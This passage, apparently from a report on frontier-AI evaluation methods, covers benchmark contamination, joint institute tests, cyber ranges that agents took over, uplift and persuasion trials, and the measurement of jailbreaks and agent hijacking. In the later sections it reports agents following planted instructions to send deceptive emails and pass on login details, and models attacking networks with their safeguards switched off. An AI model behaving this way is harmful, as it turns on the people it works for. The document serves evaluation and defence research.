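Developers train models on vast amounts of internet text, which can include public benchmarks. Contamination occurs when test questions or answers reach a model before or during a test, and it makes the score too high. (A later section covers agents that look up answers during the test.) Practice with a benchmark's format can also raise a model's score, even if the model has memorised nothing. Contamination also distorts comparisons, since two equally able models will score differently if only one was trained on the questions. Beam's developers used a fixed copy of WMDP-Chem so that every model faced the same questions, but the questions are public, and there is no way to tell from a fixed copy which models had already encountered them.

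The most direct remedy is to keep the test secret. In July 2026 NIST launched a programme to do this, called Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation (AITE). Developers can voluntarily submit models, which NIST tests on data the developers never see, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*. Researchers who contribute datasets learn how leading models perform on them. NIST is starting with models that process images as well as text, in quantum science, genomics and video analysis for public safety. It plans to expand in four phases, the first limited to a few outside models and tasks.

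AITE's first subjects concern models' usefulness more than their dangers, and keeping a test secret does not broaden what it covers. NIST has warned that results from so few datasets do not predict performance in all real uses, and that publishing a score does not mean the government approves of the model.

Scale AI also withholds the data for DualChem, which tests potentially dangerous knowledge. Its head of policy told FedScoop that models "overfit" to widely distributed tests. The questions cover subjects such as designing molecules and procedures for making them. Experts curated the questions, and reviewers with doctoral-level knowledge checked them. US government specialists helped define the scope and question categories, according to *Introducing DualChem* (Sehwag, 2026).

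Scale's researchers expected models to refuse more often when a question carried high risk and little benefit, and to answer more often in the opposite case, but they found no such pattern. The models' ratings of how serious a question was also varied significantly compared with the experts' ratings. If these findings hold up, they are more worrying than the accuracy scores, because they suggest that the safeguards do not respond to risk and benefit as they should.

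But outsiders can't easily check this finding. It depends on which questions the experts counted as high risk, and a chemist who might disagree with them can't see the questions. The accuracy scores are hard to interpret for the same reason. A top score of 67% could mean that the best models lack a third of the knowledge, or that some questions are ambiguous or have wrong answers in the key. If the benchmark were public, outsiders could look for such errors.

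Canada argues for a compromise of openness with exceptions. In UK AISI's summary of the argument, withholding sensitive datasets prevents contamination and keeps dangerous material from people who might misuse it. An institute could also let a few independent chemists read the questions in confidence, then publish how many errors they found. It should plan to replace questions regularly, because when a developer runs its own model, the questions reach the developer's computers during the first test. After that, their secrecy depends partly on the developer's promise not to keep them.

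### What the first two joint tests showed

The figures from the Network's Llama trial in late 2024 show how much a score can depend on who runs the test. For about two months, experts from the three institutes that led the trial met weekly to run public benchmarks on the model. They knew that at least two of the benchmarks were probably saturated, but this did not matter much because they wanted to compare their methods rather than learn about the model.

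The GSM8K benchmark consists of mathematical word problems for schoolchildren. All three institutes gave the model eight solved examples and had it reason step by step, and two used the same examples. SQuAD2.0 consists of questions about passages of text. Some questions cannot be answered from the passage, and a model that invents an answer to one of these loses marks. The benchmark's score, F1, combines precision (the fraction of the model's answer that is right) with recall (the fraction of the right answer that the model gives) as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). If the right answer is "mail server" and the model writes "company's mail server", precision is 2/3, recall is 1 and F1 is 0.8.

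| Institute | GSM8K, % correct | SQuAD2.0, F1 in % | Instructions for SQuAD2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 89.9, corrected to 96.2 | 77.5 | Basic, with four examples |
| United Kingdom | 94.8 | 73.3 | Basic, without examples |
| United States | 96.4 | 82.7 | Detailed, with step-by-step reasoning |

Singapore and the United States reported GSM8K scores 6.5 points apart for the same model because they tested it differently. After its members shared their code and read the transcripts together, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes traced the differences to how the programs extracted answers and to limits on the length of the model's reasoning. If the limit is too short, the model is cut off before it reaches the answer, and the program marks it wrong. If the institutes had tested two different models, they might well have reported the same gap as a difference in ability.

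On SQuAD2.0, the American score was almost ten points higher than the British one, in this case because the American team had spent extra time improving its instructions. Both scores are valid, but the British one is closer to what an ordinary user would get from a plain request, and the American one is closer to what the model can do with some help. The institutes found it useful to report a range of scores from different set-ups, which also shows readers how much the choice of instructions matters.

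The third benchmark, MMMLU, covers 14 languages, and only the American institute ran it. The model scored highest in English and much lower in Yoruba and Swahili. However, the testers had given it examples of step-by-step reasoning in English for every question, which may explain some of the gap. The members suggested writing the examples in each language with the help of native speakers.

The second joint test, on safety rules in different languages, addressed this problem. It checked whether models that seem safe in English are also safe in other languages. According to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, it also aimed to make the tests themselves more trustworthy and consistent. Kenya, South Korea, France, Canada and the EU took part alongside Australia, Singapore, Japan and the UK, so the group included speakers of several languages that English-speaking testers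 handle badly.

Safety answers are much harder to mark by machine across languages than school mathematics. The number 12 can be written the same way in Japanese and Swahili, but the wording of a refusal changes with the language, so a program that searches for English refusal phrases will miss it. A judge model can read other languages, though it may be weak in the same ones as the model under test. If it marks a polite refusal in Swahili as an answer, the testers will report a gap in the safeguards that doesn't exist. If it marks clumsy but usable instructions as nonsense, they will miss a real gap. Agreement with human markers in English therefore validates a judge model only for English, and evaluators need a fresh sample, marked by fluent speakers, for every other language in the test.

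## Agent tasks and simulated networks

A model can answer every question in a set about computer security and still fail to break into a network. An intruder has to decide what to do next, notice when a step has failed and try another, often for hours. Question sets test very little of this. Small error rates also compound over a long task. If an agent has a 95% chance of completing each step of a 32-step attack and gets one attempt at each, it will complete the attack only about 19% of the time. An agent that notices its mistakes and tries again may do far better, so evaluators have to let the model attempt the entire task to find out.

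### The parts of an agent test

An agent test starts with a goal. In the ransom case, the ministry's testers might place the agent on one computer in a simulated company network and tell it to reach the server that holds the accounts. They would give it tools, such as a command line and the means to run programs, and a scaffold, the software that connects the model to those tools. In a simple scaffold, the model reads the goal and the record of what has happened so far and writes a command, then the scaffold runs the command and adds the result to the record. This loop repeats until the model submits an answer, gives up or uses up its budget of time, money or tokens (the fragments of words that models read and write).

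These tests run in an isolated environment so that an attack on the test network cannot reach a real one. The environment also has to work correctly, which can be hard to ensure. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports on the Network's joint test of agents, in which the instructions for one hacking puzzle gave the wrong file name. That mistake alone caused four of ten attempts to fail. A keyword search of the transcripts found signs of faults in the environment in 13% of one model's failures and 40% of the other's. A stronger model would probably have worked around many of these faults, but the scores may still understate what the two models could do.

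Testers can avoid some dangers by faking the tools, for example with an email program that reports a message as sent without sending it, but this makes the test less realistic. In the same exercise, a simulated search tool for the code-sharing site GitHub did not accept a search format commonly used on the real site, and agents kept using that format.

The simplest way to score an agent is to check the final result. For instance, a program can verify that the agent has obtained secret text from the target server. Testers who know the route to the goal can also award points for milestones, to distinguish an agent that nearly succeeded from one that made no progress.

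### From single puzzles to whole networks

Capture-the-flag tasks are hacking puzzles in which the agent must find and exploit a weakness to retrieve a hidden "flag". UK AISI has 95 narrow cyber tasks in four levels of difficulty, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. Before April 2025, no model could complete the expert-level tasks. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on them 73% of the time, according to the AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. When UK AISI later tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5, it reported 71.4% for that model and 68.6% for Mythos Preview. Mythos Preview's two scores, which may come from different selections of tasks, differ by more than the two models' scores in the later test, so it would be unwise to rank the models by such a small gap.

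Even the hardest puzzles test one skill at a time, so UK AISI built The Last Ones, a cyber range that simulates a 32-step attack on a company network, from reconnaissance to full takeover. UK AISI estimates that people would need 20 hours to complete the attack. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts and averaging 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps but never finished. If UK AISI had counted only complete attacks, Opus 4.6 would have scored the same as a model that never got past the first step.

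Milestones also help to explain failures. Mythos Preview could not complete UK AISI's other range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an industrial control system. But it got stuck in the part of the range that consists of ordinary computers, so its failure is weak evidence about its ability to attack industrial equipment.

Both ranges were easier targets than many real networks because they had no active defenders, lacked common defensive tools, and did not penalise the model for actions that would have triggered security alerts. UK AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks by itself once it had access to them, but it could not say how the model would perform against well-defended ones.

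### A network with no planted way in

UK AISI built harder ranges. The hardest, Zero Energy, simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. The American security firm SpecterOps helped build it, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed its design. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that the range has stronger security controls than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted route to compromise. Success is therefore more impressive, because the model must find a weakness that the designers did not intend to leave. But until some model succeeds, nobody can be sure that the range has a solution, so a failure is harder to interpret.

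UK AISI published the results for three OpenAI models on 1 December 2026. The agents had to gain administrative control of the company's research systems and received no other instructions.

| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

An unrelated technical fault cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Many headlines used these figures, although they don't describe a typical run. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), UK AISI notes that GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different instructions. A later section discusses how much 12 successes out of 12 can prove.

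The two Astra models also worked in a way that UK AISI had not seen in its earlier ranges, where a model could get further by applying known methods. They formed hypotheses about the systems they faced, designed experiments to test those hypotheses, and built or repaired their own tools.

UK AISI lists several limits on these results, as reported in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026). The testers had switched off the models' safeguards, so the results do not apply to the versions in public use. The range had automated protection on its computers but no security team, human or AI, to respond to an attack. It was also small, with no cloud services and no real users. A smaller network gives an attacker fewer ways in but also less to search.

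The most awkward limit was a configuration error that let the models reach internal systems they should have had to break into first. They had no login details, but in effect they began as intruders who already had a foothold in the network. In the ministry's risk model, Zero Energy therefore provides evidence about moving through a network but little about getting in. UK AISI plans to test the two separately in the next version, with one starting point outside the network and one inside.

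The lack of defenders may matter more than the mistake. The security company Irregular, which worked with OpenAI on its evaluation, includes tasks on evading detection in one of its test suites. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model succeeded on 52% of these tasks, compared with 51% for GPT-5.6 Sol, though it improved greatly on most other hacking tasks. Its success on Zero Energy may therefore be partly due to the lack of defenders.

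*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) describes an experiment that added a defending AI agent to two simulated networks. In the first, an ordinary company network, the attacking agent still won. In the second, a military network, the attacker had taken over the whole network in its longest undefended session, which lasted about 22 hours, and three machines in a session of about 4 hours. With the defender present, it gained control of none of the 15 machines in about 7 hours. The comparison is rough because the sessions differed in length, but the result of the 4-hour session suggests that the defender made some difference.

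### Agents outside hacking

Evaluators can use the same design for other risks. UK AISI's benchmark for self-copying, described earlier, splits the ability into smaller agent tasks, so testers do not have to stage a model's full attempt to spread across the internet. A test of research ability could give an agent a slow program and a day to make it faster, then compare the resulting speed with what human engineers achieve in the same time. Such a test has no flag to capture, so evaluators need the human results to interpret the score.

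The Network's third joint exercise, in 2025, tested agents. Singapore led the tests on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the UK led those on hacking. The United States was not among the nine participants, though the hacking tests used an American version of one benchmark. The participants mainly wanted to learn how to test agents, not to rank models, and they withheld the models' names.

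For the fraud and leakage part, Singapore tested two models, a large closed one and a smaller open-weight one, on 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Some tasks were harmful requests, and the agent passed if it refused. Others were harmless, but a file or website that the agent had to read contained a malicious instruction, such as an order to send the user's money to a stranger. The rest were harmless but easy to handle badly. For example, an agent asked to post some messages from a file should notice that one of them contains a password.

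The larger model passed 46% of the tasks on average and the smaller one 23%. In the previous joint test, which used conversations, pass rates had reached about 99%, and even the worst category had a higher pass rate than the best agent results. The models and tasks were different, so the size of the drop means little, but Seah and colleagues think the drop may point to greater safety problems in agents.

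The pass rate also mixes safety with competence. An agent failed a harmless task if it refused the task or could not work the tools, and in English about 30% of harmless tasks failed in execution. On some tasks the agents looked safer in Farsi than in English, but the Canadian testers suspected that they were just worse at following malicious instructions in Farsi. If so, models will become less safe in Farsi as they improve. As a partial remedy, France's institute suggested recording separately whether the agent's tools had worked.

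Judge models were unreliable at marking these transcripts. One model's marks differed from those of human markers on 15% to 36% of tasks, depending on the language, and the other's on 23% to 41%. Disagreement was greatest in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. The judge models were usually too lenient. In one case, a judge model's output noted that the agent had begun a harmful task, then classified the outcome as an outright refusal.

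Agent tests also need computing infrastructure that some members may lack. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) examines the role of Kenya's institute, which wrote ten new fraud tasks, translated the dataset into Kiswahili and marked results. Singapore ran Kenya's tasks on its own platform, and the study found no record that Kenya ran any models itself.

In the hacking part, UK AISI, the EU AI Office and Australia tested two open-weight models on 119 puzzles, with ten attempts at each, and changed one setting at a time. Removing a tool or rewording the instructions had no significant effect, while the choice of benchmark had the largest effect. These models were much weaker than those that solved Zero Energy, so other settings may matter more for newer ones. The transcripts also showed problems that a developer could not identify from success rates alone. One model gave up in about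 40% of its failed runs, while the other rarely gave up but got stuck repeating nearly the same reasoning in 55% of its attempts.

### Accuracy and reliability

Of the 79 puzzles in the easier set, one model had mixed results on 45, solving each in some attempts and failing it in others. The other model had mixed results on 39. Since this was about half the set, a score based on one attempt per puzzle would have depended partly on chance.

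In Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), a group of researchers argues that evaluators should measure this variation between runs in its own right. They object that the American draft guide treats the number of attempts mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. They want the guide to require repeated runs of each task rather than leave them optional, and they use five runs themselves.

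Their reasoning is easiest to see with two invented agents that both succeed 70% of the time. The first always solves seven of ten tasks and never solves the other three. The second has a 70% chance on every task. A hospital could use the first agent safely by keeping those three tasks for its staff, but it could not predict when the second would fail. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measure the difference with a score for outcome consistency, which is the average over all tasks of

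(2*p* − 1)²,

where *p* is the share of runs in which the agent solves the task. The first agent scores 1. The second scores 0.16 if the testers run each task a very large number of times. With only five runs its expected score is about 0.33, because chance produces some tasks with five successes, so a small number of runs makes erratic agents look steadier than they are.

Besides consistency, their scheme covers robustness, predictability and safety. Robustness is how much of its accuracy an agent keeps when testers reword the instructions, rearrange the data or make a tool fail. Predictability is how well the agent's stated confidence matches its results. Safety, in the narrow sense used here, depends on how often the agent breaks set rules and how much damage it does when it breaks them. The researchers leave safety out of their overall reliability score because an average could hide a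 rare disaster, such as a deleted database.

They applied these measures to 15 models on two benchmarks and found that over two years, reliability had improved only slightly while accuracy rose steadily. Agents often coped well with broken tools but failed when a request was reworded. Some of the apparent unreliability came from the tests. The customer service benchmark had errors in its answer key, so an agent that was confident and right could count as overconfident. When the researchers removed the faulty tasks, predictability improved for almost every agent. They call the findings preliminary, and their comment covers models released up to late 2025.

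The argument is strongest for people who want to rely on an agent. A criminal may need only one success. Mythos Preview completed the attack on The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts. If its true success rate is 30% and the attempts are independent, it has a 97% chance of at least one success in ten more. But a failed attack on a real company may alert its security team, so the attacker may not get ten attempts. Reliability therefore matters for misuse too, especially against monitored targets. On Zero Energy the two Astra models had perfectly consistent outcomes, although GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took about a third of its median time.

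### How quickly the tests wear out

UK AISI took five months to design, build and secure the Zero Energy range, and the models solved it the first time it was used. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) quotes the institute's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, as writing that he had expected it "to hold for a lot longer". The older ranges had not stayed difficult for long either. According to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*, a newer version of Mythos Preview doubled its predecessor's success rate on The Last Ones and solved Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts.

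Such a test is cheap to run compared with building the range. At the median cost, 12 runs of GPT-6.2 Astra come to about $2,000, while the range took scarce specialists months to build. An institute that builds each range by hand has to start the next one before it knows how the best models will do on the current one.

A solved range still has some use. Zero Energy still distinguishes the Astra models from GPT-5.6 Sol, and UK AISI plans to try other developers' models on it. Time and cost can also show progress after success rates have reached 100%, as they did between the two Astra models. But the range can no longer show the limits of the best models' abilities, and UK AISI describes the results as a lower bound.

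Letting software build the ranges is one way to cut the cost. *RangeFactory* (2026) presents 1,148 ranges, made by placing each of 287 chains of attack steps in four kinds of network. Each run lasts at most an hour, whereas a typical successful run on Zero Energy took 15 hours. Each range also contains a chain that its builders put there, so these ranges could replace The Last Ones more easily than they could replace Zero Energy.

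Evaluators can also test models on real products. Irregular uses current software and devices without planting flaws in them, and it gets new targets whenever companies release new versions. GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Neither solved any at the highest of the four difficulty levels, so the test can still measure progress in more capable models. The difficulty levels are not fully reliable, because Irregular has to predict how hard each challenge will be. GPT-6 Astra solved 39% of the "hard" challenges but only 30% of the "medium" ones. It also found previously unknown flaws in widely used software and mobile devices, which Irregular is reporting to the companies concerned. Irregular has withheld the technical details because some of the flaws may still be open to attack, so outsiders cannot yet check these findings.

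## Tests that need people: uplift trials, persuasion experiments and attacks on safeguards

The agents that solved Zero Energy worked without human help. The small criminal group in the ministry's risk model would more likely ask a model questions, misread some of the answers and give up where an expert would carry on. To find out how much a model helps such people, evaluators have to watch people use it.

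### How an uplift trial works

An uplift trial gives the same task to two groups, one with access to an AI model and the other with only ordinary tools such as web search. The uplift is the difference between their results. Researchers assign people to the groups at random, because people who choose to work with AI may also be more motivated or better with computers, and either could explain a higher score. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests of AI, notes that these trials matter more now that models score close to the maximum on many question sets.

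Suppose the ministry recruits 120 people with basic computing skills and asks each of them to get from one computer in a cyber range to the server that holds the accounts. Sixty have the new model and sixty have a search engine. After a week, 12 people with the model have succeeded (20%), compared with 7 of the others (about 12%). The difference is 8 percentage points, and its 95% confidence interval is roughly

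*d* ± 1.96 × √[*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n* + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/*n*],

where *d* is the difference, *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two success rates and *n* is the number of people in each group. Here it runs from about −5 to +21 points. The model may slightly hinder people, or it may more than double their success rate. The ministry could truthfully announce that it had found no significant difference, but anyone who took this to mean that the model was harmless would be making a mistake.

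The ministry should have worked out beforehand how many people it needed. A trial's power is the probability that it detects an effect of a given size if the effect exists, and researchers often aim for 80%. To detect a rise from 12% to 20% with that power, each group needs about

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / *d*²,

or about 325 people. (The 0.84 is the value that corresponds to 80% power.) With 60 people in each group, the power is only about 22%. Smaller effects are much more expensive to detect, since halving the difference roughly quadruples the number of people needed.

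The ministry's trial would still be of ordinary size. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 specialists for *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, and the specialists' uplift studies had a median of 110 participants.

### Novices in a laboratory

The non-profit Active Site ran the largest public trial of whether AI helps novices with laboratory biology. From June to August 2025, 153 people with very little laboratory experience attended up to 39 four-hour sessions. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the five tasks they worked on, which together stand in for building a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers gave participants goals but no instructions. Both groups could use the internet, and one could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that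 normally block dangerous answers.

Only 4 of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). The ratio of the two success rates has a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is consistent with AI cutting success to about a quarter or more than doubling it. The team had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. Because so few people finished in either group, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

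Outside experts had also been too optimistic. Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed biosecurity experts, virologists and superforecasters (people with a strong record of predicting events) in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. According to Hong and colleagues, the forecasts were 12% without AI and 27% with it.

The researchers learned more from smaller steps. In the cell-growing task, 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the others, and the AI group finished about six days earlier. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. An analysis that pooled all five tasks estimated that AI makes success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The researchers added this analysis after the trial because few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than the comparison they had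 registered in advance. Still, the results together suggest a modest benefit.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found a far larger effect on biology tasks done entirely on a computer. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet, with an interval from 2.63 to 6.87. The 57 participants had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. On three of the four question sets with expert scores, novices with AI beat experts without it, although the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question. The models alone often scored higher than the novices using them, which suggests that many participants didn't know how to use them well.

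One explanation for the gap between the two studies is that laboratory work depends on manual skill, which people can't easily learn from text. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) found another reason in the Active Site transcripts and notebooks. In one task, participants had to choose materials and a method before starting the practical work. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having requested the right materials. According to the notebooks, only 29 of them used the right materials with the right method, and 12 of those 29 completed the task. The success rate in the practical part may therefore have been as high as 41% rather than 21%.

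Much of the trouble came from bad advice, and Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of those mistakes. A new trial might therefore find more uplift, but nobody knows how many of the people who started with the wrong materials would have failed anyway.

### Participants, tasks and comparisons

For uplift trials, the Network's July 2026 guidance refers evaluators to RAND's *Preliminary suggestions for rigorous GPAI model evaluations* (2025), which organizes practices from fields such as psychology, economics and biology by stage, from design to documentation. These practices are meant to ensure that the model caused any difference the trial finds, that the result holds outside the trial and that others can reproduce it.

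Researchers can't recruit terrorists, so they have to choose stand-ins. An Amazon-led team set a minimum and a maximum level of knowledge. In chemistry, for example, participants needed at least one college course but could not have finished a degree. Participants' skill with AI matters too. One specialist told Paskov and colleagues that people who have never used AI may show little uplift, yet succeed after six months of practice. Active Site gave everyone four hours of training, but 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for a model to examine. A trial of today's users may therefore be a poor guide to how much the same model will help people in two years, which is often what a government wants to know.

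The task participants are given also limits what a trial can show. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, the Amazon-led team of Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) asked participants to plan chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. Experts graded the plans without knowing who had used a model. One group had the model from the start, another never had it, and a third planned without it on the first day and revised its plans with it on the second. This design separates help with writing a new plan from help with improving an existing one, which matters because attackers who already have a plan may need a different kind of help.

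The instructions in the AI-assisted plans sometimes earned ratings as high as an expert's, but the team confirmed material uplift only for radiological weapons. These results are for written plans, and the Active Site trial shows that many people can fail to turn a plan into a finished product. A trial also covers only the way of causing harm that it tests, so a model that doesn't help with that one may still help with another.

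Choosing a comparison group is hard because AI is now part of many ordinary tools. Active Site blocked even the AI summaries in search results, which makes the comparison clean but less like the way people now search. Beam's developers instead compared Beam with Kimi K3, a Chinese model, to see what releasing Beam would add to the risk. This is a sensible basis for a decision about one release, but it can hide risk that builds up slowly over several. If each of five new models adds three percentage points to attackers' success rate, no single comparison looks alarming, yet the total rise is 15 points.

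The Beam trial also shows that a very small trial can establish little. Ten people used each model. Nine scored zero with Beam, and eight scored zero with Kimi. The *Beam Model Technical Report* acknowledges that the study is not statistically significant, but still concludes that neither model gives novices material help. Ten people per model are too few to support that conclusion, because when 1 person in 10 scores above zero, the 95% interval for the true share reaches about 45%.

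### Blinding, cheating and models that go out of date

People in an uplift trial know whether they are using an AI model, whereas patients in a drug trial don't know whether their pill is a dummy. What they expect from the model may make them try harder or give up sooner. Beam's developers could hide the models' names because both groups had a model. Active Site could only hide who was in which group from the people judging the results, so it gave participants code names and mixed the two groups' samples before assessment.

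Members of the comparison group can also cheat by opening a chatbot. Active Site lent participants laptops and phones that blocked AI services. In the exit survey, 4 of the 76 people in the internet group admitted to using AI occasionally, and excluding them did not change any conclusion. Paying people for success makes them try as hard as a real attacker might, but also gives them a reason to cheat. Most participants in the written part of Zhang and colleagues' study received hourly pay with no bonus for results, which avoids giving them that reason but may mean they try less hard.

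Long trials are more realistic, but the models may change partway through. OpenAI released GPT-5 around the sixth week of the Active Site trial, and Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.1 to participants' accounts four days before the end. The researchers gave the AI group both, so the trial tested access to a changing set of models. Companies can also alter a model without telling anyone. One specialist told Paskov and colleagues that a model had started to refuse more requests while the team was still designing its study. Developers could prevent this by guaranteeing researchers a fixed version until the trial ends.

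In a post for METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI models, one of the people behind the Active Site trial says it cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year to prepare. The post proposes a large trial of several models about every six months, with quicker tests for each release in between. If a trial reveals a danger, the developer can strengthen the safeguards of a model already in use, unless its weights have been published.

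### How models change people's minds

A persuasion experiment is also a randomised comparison, but a conversation takes minutes and people can take part from home, so researchers can recruit enough people to detect small effects. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), published in *Science*, reports three such experiments that UK AISI staff and university researchers ran with 76,977 adults in the UK. Participants rated their agreement with political statements from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation with one of 19 models. The researchers instructed each model to argue for a position on one of 707 issues. They then compared the participants' opinions with those of a control group that had no such conversation.

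The team also asked some people to read a 200-word message written by the same model, because a political campaign without a chatbot would still send out leaflets. Conversations with OpenAI's GPT-4o changed opinions 41% more than its written message did, and for GPT-4.5 the difference was 52%. A month later, between 36% and 42% of the effect of the GPT-4o conversations remained.

The table shows how many points each change added to persuasion on the 100-point scale, and what happened to the share of accurate claims.

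| Change | Added persuasion | Accuracy of claims |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times more computing power in training | 1.6 points | Higher in larger models trained the same way afterwards |
| A second model picks the most persuasive of several replies (open models) | 2.3 points | 2 percentage points lower |
| GPT-4o of March 2025 instead of August 2024 | 3.5 points | 13 percentage points lower |
| Instruction to use facts and evidence | 2.3 points | 62% instead of 78% for the newer GPT-4o |
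| Information about the person | 0.4 points | No figure |

Tailoring arguments to each person, which many people fear AI will do, had the smallest effect. Model size mattered less than how developers trained and instructed the models. A small open model that could run on a laptop became at least as persuasive as the older GPT-4o when a second model chose its replies. The European code of practice covers manipulation only by the most advanced models, so it leaves out small models like this one.

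The models persuaded people mainly by making many factual claims. When told to use facts and evidence, the newer GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under other instructions, and more of them were wrong. The false claims don't seem to have caused the persuasion, because when the researchers told one model to make up information, its accuracy fell but it did not become more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that the most persuasive combination of methods would have an effect of about 16 points, and that 30% of its claims would be inaccurate, compared with 16% of claims on average. They measured accuracy using an AI model with web search, whose ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers.

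The participants were paid volunteers, and people may be less willing to discuss politics with a chatbot in ordinary life. However, the participants could collect their fee after two exchanges and stayed for seven on average. It is less clear what a change on a 100-point scale means for how people vote.

### Measuring the strength of safeguards

Active Site's participants used models without the usual filters, so the trial doesn't show what they could have learned from the public versions. About 90% of participants in Zhang and colleagues' computer-based study said they had little difficulty getting information that could serve harmful ends, so the safeguards did not seem to hinder them much. In a safeguard test, experts examine the safeguards directly by trying to get prohibited help from a model. A jailbreak is an input that makes a model give help it is supposed to refuse.

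How hard a jailbreak is to find is often more informative than whether one exists. Testers should therefore report how many hours they needed, what skills they had, and whether their method worked for one question or for a whole subject. They should also check whether the answers were useful, and test again after the developer tries to fix the problem.

Suppose two specialists attack the safeguards of the ministry's model. After 6 hours they have a method that gets answers to 45 of 50 prohibited questions. The developer changes its filters, and the same method now works on only 3. The specialists then need another 30 hours to find a new method that works on as many questions. The new filters seem to have made such a method take about five times as long to find. But a fresh team might need longer, because the specialists had already learned a lot about the model, or it might think of something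 in an hour that they had missed. If the specialists had found nothing in 30 hours, that time would have been only a minimum for people like them, and a larger group might still have succeeded.

Testers need to ask harmless questions too, because a model that refused everything would withstand every attack. The METR post suggests introducing safeguards before a trial shows an urgent need for them, partly to give developers time to reduce mistaken refusals of scientific questions.

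CAISI's published tests mostly use a simpler measure, the share of requests that a model answers. In September 2025, NIST reported that DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American models. The 8% is a share of different requests, so the American safeguards could fail more often against a determined person who tries many methods to get one particular answer.

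CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), published about three weeks after the Chinese model's release, found more mixed results. The testers made 30 clearly malicious requests for help with cyber attacks. GLM-5.2 refused most of them, even when the testers used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. The jailbreaks also often made its answers less detailed, which a count of refusals would not show.

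The same model, working as an agent, refused none of ten tasks that involved writing programs to exploit software flaws. The tasks did not state a malicious purpose, so the safeguards seem to respond to a stated purpose, which an attacker can leave out. Ten tasks is a small sample, but a model that refused a quarter of such tasks would have only about a 6% chance of refusing none of the ten. GLM-5.2 also answered sensitive biology questions much more often than the American models did, though less often than other Chinese models.

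CAISI tested the American models with their public versions' filters. It tested GLM-5.2 without added filters, as someone running a private copy would use it, so Z.ai's online service might give different results. Because GLM-5.2's weights are public, people can also modify the model, but these tests measure only how easy it is to misuse by prompting.

### Agents that obey planted instructions

A jailbreak serves the person using the model, whereas agent hijacking harms that person by making the agent follow an instruction that someone else has planted. The Network's joint test of agents also covered hijacking. DeepSeek agents were 12 times as likely as American ones to follow such instructions, and in a simulation they sent deceptive emails, ran malicious software and passed on login details.

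CAISI tested GLM-5.2 against 31 publicly known attacks delivered through emails, calendar entries and documents. For each model, it chose the attack that worked best on practice cases and then measured that attack's success on new ones, so a lucky practice result could not inflate the score. None of the attacks hijacked GLM-5.2. Because a developer can train a model to resist known attacks, CAISI also used an automated system that develops new ones for each model and records how success rises with the number tried. GLM-5.2 resisted these attacks for longer than the other open-weight models, but not for as long as the closed American ones.

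This harder test covered only one malicious task and one place to hide the instruction, and CAISI says only that GLM-5.2 is "probably" more robust than other open-weight models. The number of attempts is still the more useful result for a company that wants an agent to read its email, because an attacker who wants that company's data can keep trying.

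## Testing how a model tends to behave when it may know it is being tested

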